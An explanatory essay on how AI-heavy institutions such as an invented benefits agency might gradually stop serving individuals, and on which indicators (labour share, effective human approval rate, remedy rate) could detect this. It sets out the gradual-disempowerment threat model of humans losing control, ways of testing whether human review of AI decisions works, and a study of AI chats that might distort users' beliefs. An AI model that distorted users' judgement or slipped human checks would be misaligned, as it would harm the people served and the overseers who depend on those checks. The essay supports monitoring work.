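# Indicators for detecting when AI-heavy institutions stop serving individual people

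## Why institutions serve people, and how AI could change that

An AI-heavy institution is a public or private organisation in which AI systems do much of the work and make or shape many of the decisions. One example would be a state benefits agency where software reads applications, calculates payments, flags suspected fraud and drafts refusals, while a small staff handles the cases the software sets aside. Others would be an online marketplace where AI ranks sellers, answers customers and suspends accounts that look suspicious, and a health insurer whose model recommends whether to pay each claim for treatment. These examples are invented, but all are possible with current technology.

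Drift is a lasting decline in how well an institution serves the individuals it exists to serve. The benefits agency drifts if, year after year, it turns away more people who qualify for help. The marketplace drifts if sellers who lost their accounts by mistake find it increasingly hard to reach anyone who can restore them. The insurer drifts if it pays a shrinking share of valid claims, or pays only the patients who dispute its decisions. An institution can drift even while its costs fall and its profits rise. Neither one bad month nor a service that has always been poor counts as drift, because drift requires a lasting decline. Company directors answer to shareholders, so whoever monitors an insurer has to decide at the outset that policyholders are the people it exists to serve.

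Budget cuts, bad software and bad management can all cause drift, and did so long before AI. Gradual disempowerment, a hypothesis about why institutions serve people, gives a reason to expect a further effect from AI. According to this hypothesis, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them.

### The argument from dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve human wants fairly well but are not guaranteed to. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts: voting, choosing what to buy, striking, boycotting and going to court. The systems also stay in line without anyone intending it, because institutions need people. A government that lives on taxes from skilled work gains by educating its citizens, and a ruler who relies on human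 police and soldiers has to give orders that they will obey. Companies need workers, and they need customers with money, most of whom earn it by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has made up around 60% of output for over a century. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a modern society without it.

AI could remove institutions' need for human workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete across nearly all mental work, so there may be little left to move on to. Competition creates pressure to adopt AI, because a firm that has people check every decision loses ground to one that does not. A firm can copy software for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing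 people also brings payroll taxes and safety rules that running software mostly avoids. Once workers and employers expect a skill to lose its value, they stop investing in it, which speeds up its decline. All this could happen without a conspiracy, even if every AI system involved does exactly what its operator asked. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on AI that can replace human labour in general, argues that states and companies lose their incentive to care about people when money spent on data centres can buy the results that once required staff.

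Votes and lawsuits do not depend on anyone's usefulness, so the argument must also show that these explicit controls would weaken if institutions depended less on people. Much of the dispute is about this step, which is easier to make for markets than for governments. Customers influence companies through their spending, so people who lose their wages lose that influence too, and a strike has little force against an employer who can run the business without the strikers. For governments, Kulveit and colleagues suppose that elections continue but that politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones. Citizens may find the law too complex to use without AI of their own. Protest has less force against a state that needs little cooperation and can predict unrest. A government that draws little revenue from its citizens also loses less when it restricts their rights.

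The same sequence looks mundane in the benefits agency. Ministers once had a fiscal reason to get claimants healthy and back into taxable work, and caseworkers who met claimants could bend a rule or complain to a superior. If AI removes the value of claimants' future work and then replaces the caseworkers, claimants are left with the right to vote and the right to appeal, and the government loses little by disappointing them.

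The obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, would protect people's purchasing power. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on it for income, which would give the state economic leverage over them. Companies could also spend their growing profits on shaping the rules. Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to a permanent loss of human control and possibly extinction. The earlier steps are reason enough to worry about the agency, even for readers who reject those last ones.

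This process can start while people still have their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real use of AI language models, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well than the work of human-only teams would, important work could move away from what people want even while humans still take part in it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar process inside government. Officials come to treat human deliberation as a bottleneck and bypass it, and each time they do, the institution gets worse at deliberating. In Sahoo's model, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. Those figures come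 from a simulation that uses no data from any real government, so they illustrate a mechanism and should not serve as a forecast.

### Does service follow need?

Some historical evidence supports the premise. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that states grew more responsive as they came to rely on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. They add that South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in public education even when they were autocracies, and that both became democracies about two generations later.

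But need alone does not produce care. Plantation owners needed the labour of enslaved people and extracted it by force. A more defensible premise is that an institution has reason to treat people well when it needs something they can withhold. Workers who can quit have that power, as do taxpayers who can evade taxes and soldiers who can desert.

Oil provides a sharper test, because it can fund a government without taxes on its citizens. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a government that relies largely on such outside income and relatively little on taxes. If depending on citizens keeps governments responsive, rentier states should treat their citizens worse than similar states that have to tax.

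Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum wealth makes authoritarian regimes more durable, increases some types of corruption, and, under certain conditions, is associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, had reached the opposite conclusion on the first of those harms. They pointed out that countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways, and that a simple comparison attributes the effects of those differences to oil. So they followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800 for some measures. Growing reliance on resources was not associated with authoritarian rule, and many of their models suggested a "resource blessing". Among 53 resource-reliant countries, they found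 the predicted pattern in only eight and the reverse in 19.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and concluded that both camps were partly right. For most of those two centuries there was hardly any oil to study, and as late as 1949 only four countries produced significant amounts. Until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profit, so governments did not depend on it. Many governments then nationalised their oil industries. By one estimate the paper cites, the government share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers.

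They also found a flaw in judging oil states only against their own past. Those states became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but the rest of the world democratized much more. Leaving out that comparison can make oil look good for democracy.

Their reply is persuasive about timing, since a theory of governments living on oil money can only apply where governments receive it. It is less decisive about the size of the effect, because the estimate depends on which year is used as the break. With a break at 1980, a large rise in oil income (one standard deviation, or $2,618 per person) lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years; with a break at 1984, it lowers the score by 4.7 points. The reply is also less decisive about cause, and Andersen and Ross concede that they cannot prove that nationalisation produced the change. They also point to studies in which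 oil keeps autocracies in power but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. That finding should reassure people in established democracies, as should the record of Norway and Botswana, which van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, counts among the resource-rich countries that did well.

Democracy scores are only a distant measure of whether people get school places or clean water. *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez, 2016) looked at such services more directly in Colombian municipalities, which fund them partly from property tax and, in some places, partly from oil royalties. Towns have little control over sudden changes in either source. Tax receipts rise when a national institute revalues property on its own timetable, and royalties move with the world oil price. Extra property tax raised school enrolment and water quality, and made towns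 more likely to provide health insurance to all their poor residents. The same amount of extra royalties had almost no effect, even though the law reserved royalties for education, health and water until towns met set targets. The tax effects were at least ten times as large. Extra royalties also made it more likely that a national watchdog would prosecute the mayor and senior officials, find them guilty and remove them from office.

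Martínez attributes this to people watching their own money more closely. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence on services. Protests over local services seemed to become more likely as tax revenue rose and less likely as royalties rose, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Evidence from Norway points to a different conclusion. In *Local natural resource curse?*, Borge, Parmer and Torvik (2015) compared local governments with and without hydropower income. They measured efficiency as the output of six services, from schools to elderly care, divided by spending on them. Richer local governments were less efficient, but hydropower income reduced efficiency no more than tax income did. Borge and colleagues also question the theory itself, asking why voters should mind a wasted dollar of tax more than a wasted dollar of resource income, when both could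 have paid for something they want. They describe this part of their study as less convincing than the rest. It may also matter that Norway's central government sets most local tax rates, so a rise in local tax revenue is not clearly a charge that the local government has imposed on residents.

Together, the studies support a modest version of the premise. Governments that need their citizens' money less sometimes serve them less, most visibly where other checks are weak, and strong institutions can prevent this. How far the finding applies to AI is a matter of judgement. Oil states still needed human teachers, clerks and police, whereas an AI-heavy state might need far fewer, so the oil record could understate the danger. It could also overstate the danger for countries with independent courts and long habits of voting, because much of the damage from oil occurred in states that were already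 autocratic. Nobody has measured how large either effect is.

### What the critics say

Many people receive good service from institutions that don't need them economically. Courts enforce a retired person's right to a pension regardless of whether that person still works, and hospitals treat children and people with severe disabilities. Law, professional duty and ownership seem to secure this service, and perhaps they could secure it for everyone if the whole population lived on savings, shares and public payments, much as pensioners do now.

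Today's pensioners live among workers who vote, have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so the protection of people without leverage may rest on the leverage of everybody else. The example of pensioners therefore doesn't show what would happen if nearly everyone lost leverage at once. On ownership, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a fair warning that owners can lose influence, but less of a warning that institutions will stop serving them, because an aristocrat could lose a great deal of power and remain very comfortable.

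Professional norms raise a more practical problem. A nurse or caseworker brings a sense of duty to the job, and if the institution replaces that person with software, the duty survives only if somebody builds it into the new system and checks that it works. The change can go well, since software does not get tired or take bribes. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect that AI-run government could reduce petty corruption and improve public services, at least on the surface.

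Other critics think the argument gets the direction of the effect wrong. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply to the hypothesis, argues that AI which reliably does what people intend could make better decisions than selfish or incompetent humans and could increase people's effective control over events. It even suggests that refusing to hand over control to such AI could be a grave mistake. For example, a claimant who could never afford a lawyer can now have an AI system explain a refusal and draft the appeal in minutes. Kulveit and colleagues want something similar, AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But a well-drafted appeal changes little if the agency has better AI than the claimant or if nobody with authority reads it.

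According to the same reply, a sudden AI takeover might leave no chance to respond, but a gradual problem would let people study it as it unfolds and deal with it better than they could today. This is probably right, provided that somebody notices the problem. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how people might fail to notice because the first leaders to adopt AI succeed, their success encourages competitors to follow, and signs of trouble appear only later. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely any such scenario is. Optimists therefore need good measurement at least as much as pessimists do.

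Finally, one can doubt that existing institutions serve people fairly well. Kulveit and colleagues assert this but do not measure it, and they say they do not claim the service is complete or just. Their own examples include the tobacco industry, which spent decades bending public policy and opinion to protect its sales, even though the economy depended on human workers and customers throughout. If institutions were serving many people badly all along, AI might improve matters, and a return to the old level would be a poor goal. An institution that shows no drift may therefore still serve people badly, and one that has drifted may still serve them well enough.

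### Why the individual is the unit

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may grow richer while losing influence. In the relative case, the economy grows and the usual statistics look healthy, so national totals would be poor indicators of this loss, as would an institution's own averages.

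Suppose the benefits agency pays 100,000 people $1,000 a month each. It brings in an AI system, saves money on administration and passes on some of the saving. Now 97,000 people receive $1,050, but the system wrongly cuts off the other 3,000, who receive nothing and cannot pay their rent. Accurate statistics would still show an improvement. The average payment across the original group has risen from $1,000 to $1,018.50, and the median has risen by 5%. A survey of current recipients would find them all better off, because the 3,000 are no longer on the agency's list.

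The argument from dependence gives a reason to expect this kind of harm. An institution would first stop needing the people with the least to withhold, who will often be ill, poor or out of work, and who have little effect on any total. Explicit controls also work one person at a time, as when a claimant appeals or a patient sues.

The number of people an AI system wrongly cuts off has to be compared with the number before it, because human caseworkers make the same mistake. If they wrongly cut off 4,000 people a year and the new system cuts off 3,000, the agency has improved on that measure, and reporting only the 3,000 would mislead. It also matters whether the same people are affected each year. Tired staff make errors at random, so their 4,000 errors mostly affect different people each year, but software that misreads irregular wages may cut off the same 3,000 people every year. For those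 people, the service has stopped working even though the overall error rate has fallen.

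## Choosing indicators and fixing a starting point

Suppose a national auditor, or a charity that advises claimants, wants to know whether the benefits agency is gradually ceasing to serve individual people. Before measuring anything, the auditor or charity has to decide which organisations to include, whose treatment to follow, what the agency owes those people and what level of service counts as normal. A careless choice on any of these can hide the change.

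### Which institution, which people, and what it owes them

A benefits agency may rent its eligibility software from a contractor, take income figures from the tax office and send disputes to a separate tribunal. A claimant who loses a payment because of a wrong tax record suffers the same loss whoever kept the record. If the monitor examines only the agency's staff and software, it won't attribute that mistake to anyone. Monitoring works better when it starts from the decision and includes every organisation that can change the result.

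To track the people the agency cuts off, the monitor needs to make a fixed list of everyone who held or applied for a benefit on a chosen date, and keep following them after they leave the agency's records. Some people who qualify never apply, or give up halfway through the form. The agency has no file on them, so the monitor can find them only by surveying the wider population.

Benefits law usually requires the agency to pay the right amount on time, give reasons for any refusal, and provide a way to challenge it. An insurer's duties are in the policy. A marketplace can rewrite its own terms, so the monitor should keep a copy of its promises as they stood when monitoring began. Laws change too. If parliament narrows eligibility, refusals will rise even if the agency applies the new law perfectly. Deciding a sample of new cases under both the old and the new rules would separate the effect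 of the new law from changes in how well the agency applies it.

In the World Bank study *Measuring Empowerment in Practice*, Alsop and Heinsohn (2005) recommend defining such measures locally, because the people involved and their relationships differ from country to country. They also recommend distinguishing degrees of empowerment, so that a monitor can notice gradual change. In the agency, these degrees might be that claimants formally have a right of appeal, that they use it, and that using it gets them paid.

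### What counts as normal

The invented agency now has a larger caseload than before, with 1,000,000 decisions a year, including 100,000 refusals. At the start, 10% of refusals, or 2,500 a quarter, are wrong, meaning that the claimant qualified for the money. The error rate then rises by one percentage point every quarter and reaches 24%, or 6,000 wrong refusals a quarter, after 14 quarters. Over those three and a half years, the agency wrongly refuses 61,250 claims, 26,250 more than if the error rate had stayed at 10%.

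The agency's own reports look steady throughout. It still makes a million decisions a year, refuses one claim in ten and takes the same time over each. Its spending may not change either. If the same mix of people applies and total refusals stay level, an agency that wrongly refuses 14,000 more people a year must also be paying 14,000 more who don't qualify, so the two kinds of error roughly cancel out in the budget. The agency could even publish an accuracy figure without alarming anyone, because wrong refusals rise only from 1% to 2.4% of all decisions.

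The baseline is the level of an indicator before the change the monitor is watching for, so it has to come from before the AI system starts work. A monitor who arrives after six quarters finds that 16% of refusals are wrong. Without earlier records, that looks normal, and the later rise to 24% looks like an increase of 8 points instead of 14 points from the original 10%. A late monitor can still estimate the baseline by having officials decide old files again, or by using offices that have not yet switched to the new system.

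One quarter is too short for a baseline because claims vary with the seasons and by chance. Suppose the monitor uses independent re-decision, in which people who have not seen the first result decide a random sample of cases afresh. They re-decide 400 refusals and find 40 wrong. The estimate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400), or about three percentage points either way. The true figure could easily be 8% or 12%, so a sample of that size would not reliably detect a rise of one point. Repeating the exercise for four quarters gives 1,600 cases and halves the margin. It also helps to have two officials decide some of the same cases. If they often disagree, part of the 10% reflects hard judgements rather than mistakes.

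As with the oil states, comparing an agency with its own past is not always enough. A recession could bring complicated claims to every benefits agency at once, and comparing one agency with a similar one that still relies on human caseworkers would help separate that effect from the effect of AI. The monitor should also record, alongside the baseline, the standard of service the agency owes people. Otherwise a return to 10% will be counted as success even if it falls short of that standard.

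### Existing metrics and indices

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for the economy, culture and politics. Their economic metrics include the labour share (the part of output or income that people receive for their work), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, how much AI spends without supervision, and how wealth is divided between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it; AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security forces; and how much democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

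Statistical offices already estimate the labour share. The other indicators are mostly proposals without data, and they describe whole societies, but some could be adapted to a single agency. The agency could measure unsupervised spending as the value of payments that software starts or stops with no human involved, and complexity as the share of claimants who can explain, after reading a refusal letter, why the agency refused them.

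Raymond Douglas, who wrote the paper with Kulveit and colleagues, later said that the remaining work is to choose indicators, find ways to approximate them, and build a representative set that allows for important things nobody can measure well. Douglas also warns that governments, an obvious audience for the results, may have an incentive to reduce human influence.

Two other proposals concern power. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, start by noting that there is no widely accepted metric for this erosion. They suggest tracking decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision by agreeing, whatever the others want. They would track how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them. If the benefits software can refuse a claim by itself, the smallest decisive coalition contains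 no human. The paper provides a mathematical model and a set of measures that others would have to apply.

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes mapping power between pairs of groups drawn from academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. It rejects a single total for each group because an actor can have power over one group and little over another. For each pair, the index would record one side's resources, how that side can use them, which of the other side's actions it can affect and by how much, and what is lost by complying or refusing. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommend ten steps for building an index, and Kim and colleagues have taken the first, which is to develop the theory. Panels of experts would choose the indicators and data later.

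The cost of refusing is the most useful part for the benefits agency, where a monitor could count the hours and money a claimant needs to contest a decision. The grouping is less useful because civil society includes both campaigning organisations and the public at large, so the group could gain power while many individuals in it lose theirs.

A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, aims to collect indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, described plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index that would turn the hypothesis into concrete forecasting questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus lists three live indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for human-level AI by 2030 and threats to US democracy, but none on disempowerment. Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Scaling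 Laws*, discuss the platform's labour forecasts, which include a possible fall in total employment by 2035. Forecasts can help an agency plan, but a monitor also needs to know what has already happened to the agency's claimants.

The political side has far more data. International IDEA's *GSoD Indices Methodology* (2026) describes 155 indicators for 174 countries, covering 1975 to 2025. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranks the AI policies and practices of 80 countries, and the Global Index on Responsible AI compares 135. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, laws and strategies are spreading faster than the institutions and enforcement tools needed to protect human rights. A monitor who counted laws would therefore overestimate how well they protect people.

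In *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, Snell, Mohamed and colleagues built a pilot index of how vulnerable 27 countries are to democratic decline that AI makes worse. It combines 29 indicators specific to AI with 88 general ones, and its scores run from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark. Their results show the danger of relying on a single score. New Zealand ranks tenth by the ordinary average of a country's strengths and weaknesses, but nineteenth by the geometric mean, which penalises imbalance. For example, an agency that scores 90 for speed and 40 for accuracy has the same ordinary average, 65, as an agency that scores 65 for both. The geometric mean, here the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is 60 for the uneven agency and 65 for the even one. Neither method is wrong, but an agency's speed does little to help a claimant it wrongly refuses.

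Because data were scarce, Snell and colleagues also leave missing indicators out of a country's score instead of penalising the gap, which is reasonable for a pilot. But under the same rule, the benefits agency could raise its score by no longer publishing its worst figure. A safer approach is to report each indicator separately, as International IDEA does instead of giving an overall democracy score, and to treat a figure that disappears as a warning.

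### Why AI adoption is a poor measure

Institutions often have figures on how much of their work AI does, but these figures don't show whether they still serve individual people. If AI drafts 80% of an agency's letters, caseworkers might spend the time they save phoning claimants whose forms are incomplete, or the agency might dismiss the caseworkers and leave nobody to phone.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this objection to many of the metrics under discussion, noting that programmers who have AI write all their code have not necessarily lost anything important. Losing a skill isn't conclusive either. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list how to distinguish helpful assistance from harmful displacement as an open research question.

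More detailed surveys would help. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) recommends asking firms which tasks they delegate, whether anyone audits the results, whether people can contest a decision and whether a human can override it. The answers would at least distinguish the two versions of the benefits agency, although a firm can truthfully report that humans can override decisions even if they never do.

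*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests also interviewing people who use AI in the setting being monitored. Caseworkers, for example, could describe the last time they disagreed with the software and what happened next. The monitor should choose the interviewees, and should include former staff and people whose claims failed, because an agency asked to provide volunteers will probably pick people who are satisfied.

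The same post suggests testing whether people can predict what a system will do. The monitor could show welfare advisers 200 past cases and ask them to guess each result. If they guess 170 correctly one year and 130 the next, the system has become harder for claimants to plan around. But an agency that refused everybody would be perfectly predictable, so this test needs to be used with a measure of fairness or accuracy.

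People can also report their own disempowerment, but satisfaction ratings are a poor way to measure it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a separate set of conversations, users gave higher than average approval to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. The researchers measured potential harm and usually could not observe what happened afterwards, and some users may like to defer. Even so, approval could rise while people lose control. It is safer to ask about events, such as whether a claimant's money came, how long it took, and whether the claimant managed to speak to somebody who could change the decision.

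The post's fourth suggestion is to send human reviewers faulty decisions and see whether they object, which tests whether their approval is a meaningful check.

Mathematical definitions of power also have gaps. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several. One, POWER, averages the best result a person could achieve over a range of possible goals. A claimant who receives generous payments whatever they do would score highly, despite having no control. Another, empowerment, measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next, so it doesn't count luck as control. But it ignores what the person wants, so a claimant who could change the wording of a refusal letter in twenty ways but had no way to get paid could score well.

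### Five tests for an indicator

A monitor can judge a candidate indicator by whether it tracks service to individuals, changes early, can be measured independently, is hard to fake, and moves in a known direction when service worsens. Few indicators meet all five criteria.

Many familiar statistics, such as cost per decision and the average payment, don't show how well an institution serves individuals. A leading indicator changes before people suffer harm, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Early warning matters because evictions and untreated illness are hard to undo. The monitor has to name the harm, because whether an indicator is leading depends on which harm is meant. A wrong refusal, for example, comes after a software fault but before an eviction.

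For independent measurement, someone outside the agency needs access to the cases themselves, not only the agency's summary of them. Faking an indicator should be harder than improving the service. Average waiting time is easy to fake because the agency can restart the clock each time it asks for another document.

An indicator has a known direction if whoever monitors it can say beforehand whether a rise is good or bad. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud gave the rate of sexually transmitted disease as an indicator that lacks one, because a fall might reflect either better medicine or people being too isolated to meet each other. Writing down the interpretation before the figures arrive makes it harder to explain them away later.

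The table applies these tests to the main candidates. The human share of income is the part of national income that reaches living people, whether through work, property or transfers. A consequential decision is one with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. The nominal approval share is the fraction of consequential decisions that a human must formally approve. The effective approval share is the nominal share multiplied by the catch rate, which is the fraction of wrong decisions that reviewers stop. The appeal rate is the fraction of adverse decisions that people appeal, the overturn rate is the fraction of those appeals that succeed, and the remedy rate is the fraction of all wrong decisions, appealed or not, that the institution puts right.

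| Indicator | Tracks service to individuals | Moves early | Independent measurement | Costly to fake | Known direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of income | No, it tracks leverage | Yes (leading) | Mostly, from national accounts | Partly, since firms can relabel income | Partly, since transfers can raise income and dependence together |
| Share of wealth that ordinary households own | No, it tracks leverage | Yes (leading), but slowly | Partly, since some wealth is hard to trace | Partly | Mostly: a fall means less independence |
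| Nominal approval share | No, it tracks a formal safeguard | Yes (leading) | Partly, since the agency keeps the logs | No, one click counts as approval | No |
| Effective approval share | Partly, it tracks a working safeguard | Yes (leading) | Yes, if outsiders plant the errors | Yes, if staff can't recognise the tests | Mostly: a fall weakens the safeguard |
| Appeal and overturn rates | Partly, they miss people who give up | No (lagging) | Partly, from tribunal records | No, a harder form deters appeals | No |
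| Remedy rate | Yes | No (lagging) | Yes, with independent re-decision | Yes | Yes: higher is better |
| Welfare outcomes, such as rent arrears | Yes | No (lagging) | Yes, from surveys and outside records | Yes | Yes for the harm, but not for its cause |

The income and wealth entries rest on the argument from dependence. If it is right, a falling human share of income gives early warning of worse service. But if the benefits agency serves people mainly because of law and professional duty, that share could fall for years without affecting its service. The approval shares are closer to the agency's actual decisions, but they can fall for harmless reasons, such as software making fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced.

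Lagging indicators describe people's experience more directly, but they arrive late. If the tribunal takes six months, the appeals it settles in quarter seven come from quarter five, when 15% of refusals were wrong. By quarter seven, the figure is 17%. Snell and colleagues argue for watching small early triggers because a decline involving AI may be harder to reverse than earlier ones. Nobody knows whether it will be, but a six-month delay harms a wrongly refused claimant either way.

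Good welfare figures can also be falsely reassuring. Duvenaud compares the position to that of a turkey whose farmer feeds it every day, so that each meal looks like evidence that the farmer is on its side until the day he slaughters it. A population living comfortably on payments it has no means to defend would score well on every welfare measure in the table.

The benefits agency therefore needs to pair leading indicators with lagging ones. The monitor could check the effective approval share every quarter and have officials re-decide a sample of refusals from the same months to estimate how many were wrong. If human review weakens but wrong refusals stay near 10%, better software may be making up for it, and the monitor can keep watching. If wrong refusals also rise, there is reason to act before the evictions start.

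## Measuring the human share of income and wealth

A monitor can estimate how much leverage people still have over institutions by measuring how much of a country's income and wealth reaches people, and how much of that they get by working. The labour share is the measure with the longest record.

### How statisticians calculate the labour share

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, a government agency, publishes a labour share every quarter. *Estimating the US labor share*, an article from the bureau, sets out the method:

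labour share = (employee compensation + estimated labour income of the self-employed) ÷ output

Employee compensation includes benefits as well as wages. Output is what businesses produce minus what they buy from other businesses. The headline figure covers about three-quarters of the economy and leaves out farms, non-profit organisations and government. Because government pay is excluded, the figure would not reflect the lost pay if the benefits agency dismissed all its caseworkers.

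Labour income is harder to measure for the self-employed. A plumber's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the van and tools, and no record separates the two. The bureau therefore assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees. Suppose employees earn $500 billion for 10 billion hours, or $50 an hour, and the self-employed work another 1 billion hours. The bureau counts $50 billion as pay for the work of the self-employed. If output is $1,000 billion, the labour share is 55%. If the self-employed took in $120 billion, the other $70 billion counts as income from capital.

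Under this assumption, the estimated labour income of the self-employed was higher than their entire income in 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, which is impossible. The economists Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, whose work the bureau's article summarises, attribute about a third of the fall in the labour share to the assumption. *Accounting for the self-employed in labour share estimates*, published by the OECD, matches each self-employed person with employees of the same sex, age group, industry and education, which raises the US labour share by 2.5 percentage points. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, says no method of splitting this income between labour and capital is clearly more accurate than the others. But it also says the labour share for corporations alone, which avoids the problem, moves closely with the headline figure. The fall is therefore probably real,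 although its size is uncertain.

AI could make the assumption less accurate. If a self-employed translator uses AI to double her income without working more hours, the bureau's method counts the whole increase as capital income. That label may be right if the extra output came from the software, but the money still goes to a person.

### Rival readings of a record low

*Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the US labour share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Productivity and Costs*, put it at 52.7% for the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Average hourly pay still rose 0.7% after inflation over the year to that quarter, while profit per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose 18.7%.

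It is unclear how much AI has contributed to the fall in the US labour share of national income. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), said in November 2026 that the fall had been particularly steep over the past year (EconoTimes, 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*). He also said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, though there were signs that it was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones (Reuters, 2026, *Fed's Barr*).

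Most of the fall happened too early for AI to explain. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the labour share peaking at 66.2% in late 1960 and staying mostly between 54% and 57% after 2010. So the share had lost roughly nine of the 13.5 points before the current generation of AI existed. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate the AI boom and came from a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring and capital spending.

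Economists disagree about what reduced labour's share of income before AI. Karabarbounis and Neiman examined more than 50 countries and attributed about half of the decline to cheaper investment goods, especially computers, which led firms to use more capital and less labour. Elsby and colleagues point to firms that import parts and services from countries with lower wages. Lawrence argues that technology that makes each worker more productive acts like an increase in the supply of labour, which lowers labour's share because capital and labour complement each other. Barr adds market concentration and workers' weaker bargaining power. If Karabarbounis and Neiman are right, AI may be continuing a process that began with cheaper computers.

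Part of the dispute concerns the denominator. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an analysis for the US think tank the Tax Foundation, DiSalvo and York object that the bureau's measure of output includes money that nobody receives as income. Of every dollar of gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026, nearly 17 cents went on depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software. Another 9.8 cents went in taxes on production and company profits. A new tariff therefore raises the "non-labour" share even though no investor gets the money. Employees received 68.3% of the income left after depreciation and these taxes, compared with about 69% in the late 1940s and about 75% in the 1970s. DiSalvo and York conclude that labour's share rose and then fell back to near its earlier level, so today's level is not unprecedented.

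DiSalvo and York's objection to the headlines is fair, but their figures also support a gloomier reading. Labour's share of net income is back near its late-1940s level only if self-employment income is left out. In the late 1940s, another 18% of net income went to the self-employed, many of them farmers, compared with 9.1% today. DiSalvo and York cite research suggesting that this income is mostly pay for work. If all of it is, labour's share has fallen from about 87% in the late 1940s to about 77% now, and more than half of that fall has come since 2000.

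Depreciation will matter more if companies spend heavily on AI hardware that wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. Suppose an economy produces 100, spends 15 on depreciation and pays workers 55. Labour receives 55% of gross output and 65% of net output. If depreciation rises to 25 and pay falls to 48.5, the gross share drops by 6.5 points while the net share stays at 65%. A monitor should publish both shares. The net share is better for judging how people share what is left to spend, but the gross share reflects the extra effort the economy now puts into maintaining machines, which matters for dependence.

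Comparisons between countries need the same care. The OECD also assumes that the self-employed earn what employees earn, but it divides by the output of the whole economy, so its percentages are not comparable with the bureau's. Comparisons over time also need care. The labour share for the third quarter of 2016 was 58.4% in the bureau's article, above the range in which Phillips's chart mostly sits after 2010, probably because the data were later revised. Comparing the old article's figure with today's would therefore exaggerate the fall.

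The labour share also moves with the business cycle. In the three quarters after a US recession ends, it has typically dropped by about 1.3 points. Because the share was falling long before AI, a monitor has to compare new figures with that earlier trend. If the share was already losing 0.3 points a year, a three-point fall over the next decade would show only that the old decline had continued. Comparing industries would give better evidence about AI than the national figures. The bureau publishes labour shares for individual industries, so a monitor could check whether the share falls faster in those that adopt AI early than in similar ones that adopt it late.

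### From the labour share to the human share

The human share of income also counts the rent, dividends, interest, pensions and benefits that reach living people. The three invented economies below each have a national income of 100. "Retained elsewhere" means income that stays in companies, foundations or other bodies.

| Economy | From work | From property, reaching people | Retained elsewhere | Labour share | Human share |
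|---|---|---|---|---|---|
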